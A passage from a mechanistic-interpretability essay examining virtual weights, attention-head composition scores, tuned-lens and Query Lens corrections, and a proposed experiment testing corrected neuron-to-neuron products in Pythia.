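
Both statistics remove A, which had the largest virtual weight. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them were interpretable. But as C shows, and as they also found in practice, a connection with a tiny virtual weight can get a high TWERA because its two features are so often active together. The score then mostly reflects correlation rather than the weights. Neither statistic handles inhibition well. If the early feature always prevents the later one from becoming active, the two are never active together and both scores are zero, even though the negative weight has an important effect.

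One can instead leave the weights unchanged and restrict the analysis to one kind of text. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on two-digit addition problems and found that most of the virtual weights among them made sense. Features that detect a particular number feed features that combine two digits, such as a 6 and a 9, and these feed features for the sum.

These results come from transcoder features, so some of the odd connections could be artifacts of the transcoder. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found a case that a transcoder cannot explain. They trained a transformer with one layer, 256 coordinates, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization. The product of one token's embedding vector and another token's unembedding vector is a virtual weight from input to output that skips the only layer. For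 the input "IN", the largest such weight is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse. Drift cannot explain the weight either, because this path has no layer that could change the encoding.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured how much each virtual weight affects the model's output. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing the weight raises or lowers the loss. A weight's size did not reliably predict either result. The weight from "IN" to "utions" affected the output about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths nearly always overrode its contribution. The continuations of "IN" with the largest effects were plausible upper-case ones, led by "T" and "E". But the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were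 both sensible and helpful.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), from roughly 3.3. Most virtual weights in this model can therefore be ignored, but the remaining 30% are still far too many to read, because writing out every connection had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Measuring helpfulness also takes a lot of compute, even in a one-layer model, and Turner and colleagues do not expect their measures to scale well to frontier models.

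### Links between attention heads

Attention heads have virtual weights too, but each head is a matrix instead of a single vector. Write W_OV for the matrix that determines what an earlier head writes when it attends to a position, and W_2 for the matrix with which a later head reads. Elhage and colleagues measure the link between the heads with a composition score:

composition = ‖W_2 W_OV‖ / (‖W_2‖ ‖W_OV‖)

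The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The later head can use what it reads to decide where to attend or what to copy, and measuring each use requires a different W_2. Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a two-layer model without MLPs and found a strong link into induction heads from a head that attends to the previous token. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it. A software bug had made this look like almost the only link, but a corrected figure showed several others.

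Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the composition score on the smallest GPT-2. Earlier work had identified a group of heads in this model that help complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A "mover" head in layer 9 copies a name from the text, and "inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 steer it away from the repeated name, so the model answers "Mary". Experiments on the running model had shown these links, but the composition scores of the linked heads were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

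The links became visible when Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction. The composition score between the mover head and one component of an inhibition head in layer 8 was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's components. Such a link barely raises the whole head's score, because the square of that score is a weighted average of the squared component scores. If one of 64 equally strong components scores 0.5 and the others score 0.1, the whole head scores only 0.12.

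Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights to check that the model uses these components. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the best-linked component from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, though editing one of the four heads alone had little effect. Keeping only the best-linked component in each head reduced the score from 0.7 to about 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The component that carries the signal is therefore different from the one that dominates the head's output.

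One longer link runs from a head in layer 3 that detects repeated tokens to an inhibition head in layer 7. The layer 3 head writes along two directions that match the inhibition head unusually well. Adding a vector in these directions to the stream just before the inhibition heads changed which name the mover head avoided. This is good evidence that a signal can keep the same encoding across several layers, and that the weights alone can reveal it.

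Finding no link is less informative than finding one. The same method found no standout component between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5, although induction heads are known to depend on previous-token heads. The signal may be spread over many components or may reach the induction head partly through other paths.

Merullo and colleagues started from one inhibition component and recovered most of the known group of heads from the weights alone. The test was favorable because they knew which heads to look for. When they searched for new links to the mover head, the strongest came from a head in layer 8 that seems to attend to plausible continuations of the text. Removing the linked component barely changed the mover head's behavior on the sentences about names. On ordinary text, adding the component's output vector to the stream shifted the mover head's attention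 slightly in the expected direction on average, but the results varied between examples.

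## Can learned maps between layers correct weight-based analysis?

A virtual weight leaves out everything the layers between two neurons do. William_S suggested that the tuned lens could correct for this. If translators bring states from different layers into the same form, they might do the same for neuron weights, which could improve both virtual weights and word lists. This works on toy examples, but it is much less clear that trained translators contain the information the algebra needs.

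### How to translate a neuron's weights

A translator turns the state h at layer l into A_l h + b_l, which should resemble a state at the last layer. If a neuron adds its output weights to h, the translated state becomes

A_l (h + w_out) + b_l = (A_l h + b_l) + A_l w_out

The neuron's contribution, in last-layer form, is therefore A_l w_out. The bias belongs to the state as a whole and drops out.

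Input weights follow a different rule, because the neuron must respond to the translated state exactly as it did to the original. Leaving out the bias, let z = A_m h be the translated state at layer m, so that h = A_m⁻¹ z. Then

w_in · h = w_inᵀ A_m⁻¹ z = (A_m⁻ᵀ w_in) · z

where A_m⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. If A_m doubles the first coordinate, for example, input weights of (1, 0) become (0.5, 0).

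For an early neuron at layer l and a later one at layer m, the two rules together give

corrected virtual weight = w_inᵀ A_m⁻¹ A_l w_out

A_l maps the early neuron's vector to the last layer, and A_m⁻¹ maps it back to layer m. If layers l and m have the same translator, the matrices cancel and leave the plain virtual weight.

The earlier example of a rotating block is a simple check. The early neuron writes (1, 0), the block applies the quarter turn R, and the later neuron has input weights (0, 1). The plain product is 0, but the effect through the block is 1. Suppose another block, above the later neuron, applies R again. The correct translators are then A_l = R² and A_m = R. The output weights become R²(1, 0) = (−1, 0). The inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, so the input weights become R(0, 1) = (−1, 0). Their product is 1, which matches the effect through the block.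 The upper rotation cancels out, as it should, because nothing above the later neuron can affect its input.

### Corrected word lists

For output weights, the corrected token scores are

W_U A_l w_out

The plain list covers only the neuron's direct effect on each token. The corrected list is also meant to include what later layers do with the neuron's output.

A neuron's input weights can be translated into two word lists, depending on what the neuron detects. If it detects likely next tokens, the natural scores are W_U A_m⁻ᵀ w_in. Each score measures how strongly the neuron responds to the layer-m vector that the translator maps to that token's unembedding vector. If the neuron detects the current token, the scores should instead use what the token's embedding has become by layer m. The tuned lens doesn't learn this, because it is trained only to match the model's output. To address this,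 William_S proposed training a second lens to recover the input token from each layer.

The inverse of that second lens would carry embeddings forward to layer m. It is probably safer to fit the forward map directly. If C_m is a matrix that predicts the state at layer m from the token's embedding, the scores are

Eᵀ C_mᵀ w_in

The two approaches give different answers whenever the state contains anything besides the token. Suppose the embedding is a single number with variance 1, and the state at layer m is that number plus unrelated context, also with variance 1. The best forward prediction multiplies the embedding by 1. The best backward prediction multiplies the state by 0.5, because half its variance is context, and inverting that gives 2. The inverted lens would double the neuron's apparent response to every token.

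### Problems with trained translators

Training adjusts a translator only where it affects the next-token prediction. If a direction in the stream records something that matters much later in the text, such as which character is speaking, the loss may barely depend on how the translator maps that direction. The translator's matrix then stays close to the identity along that direction, even if the model's own layers rotate it.

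A poorly trained translator can make the correction worse than no correction. Suppose nothing changes between layers l and m, and the layers above m rotate the stream by R. Both translators should then equal R and cancel. But if training leaves A_l at the identity, as it nearly did in the first third of Claude, the corrected product contains an extra R⁻¹, while the uncorrected product is already right.

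The loss also leaves the overall scale of each translator undetermined, because the final normalization divides by the size of the translated state. Doubling both A_l and b_l changes no prediction, so corrected products for different pairs of layers may be on different scales. *Sparse Readout Prism*, a 2026 paper on explaining lens scores, points out that the corpus used to fit a tuned lens or J-lens can shape which tokens the lens predicts. A neuron's corrected word list could therefore change with the corpus, even though the neuron's weights are fixed.

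Normalization is also a problem, because the lens normalizes a whole state and a weight vector is only a small part of one. Normalizing A_l w_out by itself would make a weak neuron look as strong as any other. A researcher can still apply the mean subtraction and learned scales of the final normalization, but the division depends on the rest of the state.

Inverting a translator can magnify small errors. Suppose A_m leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01, because the second hardly affects the prediction. If A_l w_out should be (1, 0) but is slightly off at (1, 0.02), A_m⁻¹ turns it into (1, 2). A neuron that reads the second coordinate then seems to receive a strong input of 2, when the true value is 0. The problem may be much worse in real networks, since Fernando and Guitchounts found that small changes to Llama's early states survive to the end along only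 a handful of directions. A translator that reproduced this behavior would have a nearly useless inverse. Keeping the translator near the identity would make it easy to invert, but it would then correct very little.

Translators also learn from correlations, which may not reflect a single neuron's effect. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value in the training text, and a later block copies only the second into a third coordinate. Weight decay favors a translator that predicts the third coordinate with a weight of 0.5 on each of the first two. A neuron that writes only to the first coordinate would then have a corrected product of 0.5 with a neuron that reads the third, even though the first neuron has no effect on the second.

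Even a perfect correction would estimate the total effect, so a researcher who wants the direct effect should leave the weights alone.

### Translating single features

The closest test of corrected word lists uses features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a model's state from a few active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the rebuilt state. These play the same roles as a neuron's input and output weights.

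In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) decoded such features with several lenses. To see which tokens a feature actually promotes, they set its activation to various strengths after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. A lens's output score is the share of these tokens that appear in its own top 25. The input score is similar, but uses the tokens on which the feature is most active in ordinary sentences.

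When applied to decoder vectors, the tuned lens had a slightly lower output score than the logit lens in all 12 combinations of model and feature dictionary, though each gap was within the margin of error. The tuned lens's translators worked well on whole states, where the KL divergence between their predictions and the model's output was 42% to 79% lower than the logit lens's. A translator can therefore decode whole states well without helping to decode the vectors that make them up.

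Lee and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The translator was trained on whole states, which combine many active features, while a single feature has a different length and structure. Length alone can't be the reason, since doubling a vector doubles A_l v and leaves the token order unchanged. Their formula also adds the translator's bias to every feature, although the bias should be left out according to the derivation above. The bias did not dominate the results, since that would have given all the features in a layer nearly the same token list and made the scores collapse. In Gemma 3 1B, the scores were 7.84% for the logit lens and 7.81% for the tuned lens, so the translators probably changed most of the lists very little.

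*VISIT* (2023), which used the logit lens to trace information through GPT-2's components, avoided learned maps partly because they apply only to the states between layers. One solution is to train a map on the component's own output. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an "attention lens" that does this for attention heads. But a separate translator for each neuron would have almost nothing to learn from except correlations, because a neuron's output always points along the same line.

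*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained translators that can rescale each coordinate of the state but cannot rotate it. On four of six models, they made intermediate states slightly less readable than the logit lens did. This seems to me weaker evidence than a failure with rotation would be, because rescaling cannot correct a rotated encoding, though the paper treats it as an especially strong negative result.

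### Query Lens

The method that Lee and colleagues propose replaces the translator with the model's own Jacobians. For a decoder vector v at layer l, Query Lens computes

W_U × (product of (I + J_k) over the later attention and MLP blocks) × v

This is the sum over paths from the discussion of virtual weights, extended to the vocabulary. For encoder vectors, Query Lens works in the other direction. It uses the Jacobians of the earlier blocks to find which change of input token would most increase the feature's activation. This provides the map from input tokens that William_S said was missing, without inverting anything.

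| Model | Output score: logit lens | Output score: tuned lens | Output score: Query Lens | Input score: logit lens | Input score: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

The output columns use decoder vectors and the input columns use encoder vectors. Indirect effects clearly matter for reading encoder vectors. For example, one GPT-2 feature decodes to "stuff", "grain" and "banks" with the logit lens, but to "food", "grocery" and "famine" with Query Lens. The gains for decoder vectors are much smaller, and even the best lens misses about 85% of the tokens a feature promotes. Query Lens's advantage over the logit lens grows with distance from the vocabulary matrix, as we would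 expect if it captures effects that build up over many layers.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that each layer reads features through its own small subspace, which they call a channel. In the smallest GPT-2, they fitted maps from features at one layer to the responses of a later layer, limiting each map to 64 dimensions. Maps to the same later layer overlapped much more than maps to different ones, and the overlap was smaller when the later layers were further apart. But they measured the overlap between the maps' column spaces, which contain what a layer writes in response, whereas what it reads depends on the row spaces. The result is therefore better evidence that each layer writes to its own subspace than that it reads from one.

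### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied translators to whole states for a different purpose. They trained a single SAE on the states from every layer of a model, treating each layer's state as a separate example. Because the stream preserves information, they expected a feature that became active at one layer to remain active at later ones. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one prompt most were active at only one.

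A change in encoding could produce this pattern. If layer 12 replaces the plural marker u with u′, the SAE needs a separate feature for each. To test this, Lawson and colleagues applied published tuned-lens translators before the SAE's encoder and their inverses after its decoder. If the translators undid these changes, features should have stayed active across more layers.

With translators, features spread over somewhat more layers on single tokens but fewer layers over many tokens. The many-token measure is the share of all variation in the active layer that occurs within individual features, which would be zero if each feature were active in only one layer. It was between 54% and 88% without translators and between 37% and 41% with them, but the two ranges cover different settings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Lawson and colleagues conclude that their findings are qualitatively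 similar with or without translators.

This is some evidence against a simple change of basis as the main reason features are confined to single layers. It is not strong, because these translators learned only what helps predict the next token, and a feature may also stop being active because the model no longer needs the information.

The experiment also shows that inversion is possible in practice but sometimes worsens the model's predictions. In Pythia 410M, replacing the model's states with rebuilt ones raised its cross-entropy by 0.41 without translators and by 0.83 with them. The SAE's reconstruction error, measured before the inversion, was slightly lower with translators, so the inverse may have magnified small errors, as in the example above. In the two smaller Pythia models, though, cross-entropy rose less with translators than without them.

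### Comparing J-lens vectors with neuron weights

Another option is to leave a neuron's weights unchanged and compare them with each token's J-lens vector at the neuron's layer. The dot product of the neuron's output weights with a token's J-lens vector estimates how much the neuron raises that token's score, including indirect effects. Comparing input weights this way also assumes that earlier layers write a concept in roughly the direction of its J-lens vector.

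In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues combined these vectors with the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by feeding each one to the next layer's MLP. They divided the length of the output by the typical output length for random vectors and called this ratio gain. The gain of J-lens vectors was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle of the network and fell again near the end. The output weights of neurons in the preceding layer, used as a control, had a gain near 1 throughout. SAE features that aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors also had high gain, while the least aligned half stayed near 1.

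Some of this gain comes from how J-lens vectors are calculated. The calculation runs through the next MLP, so it favors directions that MLP amplifies. The gain also describes the MLP's response to one vector in isolation, which could differ from its response in a real context.

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues found the closest match to each neuron's weights in a pool made up half of J-lens vectors and half of weights from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60% to 65% in the middle layers, while chance would give 50%. The result was clearer when they matched neurons to SAE features, which they sorted into six equal groups by how closely the features aligned with a few J-lens vectors. In the early part of the middle layers, the most aligned group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons' input weights,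 compared with 6% for the least aligned group. Matches with output weights were most common later in the network.

They also summed each direction's strongest connections to neurons, counting only those above the 99.9th percentile for random directions. The sums for J-lens vectors were well above the random level, but those for neurons' weights were not, so a typical neuron's virtual weights to the next layer look much like those of a random vector. This is a serious problem for virtual weights, and a translator can't solve it because very little drift can occur between adjacent layers. Interference among the many neurons is a more likely cause.

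Attention heads showed a similar preference for J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that strongly copy a given set of vectors without mixing them up. They found much clearer examples for J-lens vectors than for neuron output weights or the same J-lens vectors after a random rotation. When they switched off the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which Claude reported a concept they had added to its state fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads from the same layers did not lower this rate.

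These experiments support using J-lens vectors to interpret neurons in the middle layers. They do not test corrected products between neurons in distant layers, because they compared vectors only with weights at the same or adjacent layers. Avrahamy and colleagues avoided the need for correction more simply, by choosing layers for their main experiments where they expected the weights to align with the vocabulary already.

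### Which map answers which question?

The best map depends on what a researcher wants to know about two layers.

| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product of weights | What does one neuron contribute directly to another? | Omits indirect paths |
| Regression between layers | Which later state usually follows this earlier one? | Confuses correlation with effect |
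| Tuned-lens translators | Which next-token prediction usually follows this state? | Ignores whatever does not affect that prediction |
| Averaged Jacobian | What does a small change at one layer do to a later layer, on average? | Hides effects that depend on context |
| Crosscoder | Which vectors at different layers belong to one feature? | May merge features that occur together |
| Cross-layer transcoder | What does one feature contribute to later ones, including changes of encoding? | Describes a substitute for the model |

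For the total effect of one neuron on another, an averaged Jacobian from layer l to layer m is the most natural choice:

average total effect = w_inᵀ J_(l→m) w_out

It follows the model's actual computation between the two layers, so it doesn't need to go through the last layer or use an inverse. For a single early neuron, one can avoid computing the whole matrix by following the derivative of its activation forward through the model on each text, which gives the effects on all later neurons at once.

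An average can still be misleading. If a neuron raises a later neuron's input by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the average effect is zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026) found that few SAE features have a consistent effect along a single direction. Features tied to fixed information, such as a factual attribute, more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions. Features for operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse effects. A single map between layers should therefore work better for a neuron that detects France than for one that helps decide which earlier name to copy.

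Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders can account for changes in how each feature is encoded. A crosscoder is an SAE that takes the states of several layers as input and reconstructs each layer's state with a separate decoder. One feature for "plural" could have the decoder vector u at layer 5 and u′ at layer 30, and the angle between them would measure how much its encoding had changed. But if "France" at one layer nearly always leads to "Paris" at another, a crosscoder might merge them into one feature, much as a translator does. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design, which joined the states from all layers into one long vector. They dropped it because it describes every layer with a single set of activations, which cannot show where in the network a feature becomes active.

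The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used gives each feature a separate decoder for every layer it writes to. Suppose a feature writes u at layer 5 and (u′ − u) at layer 12. By layer 30, its total contribution is u′, and the plain dot product with a feature that reads u′ gives the right connection. No translator is needed because the feature's decoders include the change of encoding. This works only to the extent that the transcoder accurately describes the original model.

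Researchers can also match features one layer at a time. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains features so that each one in a layer predicts a small set of features in the next, then follows these links through GPT-2 Large. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what was said and one for who said it, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. A single matrix for a whole layer would not show these differences between features.

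### A direct test on neurons

Lee and colleagues tested something close to William_S's proposal, but they used SAE and transcoder features and applied it only to word lists. Tests of the full correction on ordinary MLP neurons, including products between distant neurons, are hard to find. Belrose and colleagues released translators for several Pythia models, so such a test would require little training.

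The experiment could start with a few thousand pairs of neurons in Pythia 410M, separated by 1, 4 or 12 layers. Some pairs should be random and others from the top of each method's list, since a method may be accurate on average but wrong about the strongest connections. On new text, the experimenter would slightly increase the early neuron's activation and record the change in the later neuron's input. This gives the total effect at that position. Repeating the measurement while holding the outputs of all the layers in between fixed gives the direct effect. After accounting for normalization, the plain product should predict the direct effect almost perfectly, and if it doesn't, there is a mistake in the setup.

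The main test would compare how well the plain product, the corrected product, a regression map and an averaged Jacobian each predict the total effect. The corrected product also needs controls. A translator close to the identity gives almost the same prediction as the plain product, so it could look accurate without correcting anything. Using translators from the wrong layers would show whether the match between layer and translator matters, and training translators from a random initial matrix would show how much the result depends on the starting point.

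If the corrected product beat both the plain product and the controls at long distances, the proposal would work. If only the averaged Jacobian did, a single map could predict indirect effects, but the tuned lens would be the wrong way to learn it. If no map beat the plain product, the variation between texts would help explain why. Large effects that change sign from one text to another would mean no fixed map can work, while small effects everywhere would mean there was little to correct.
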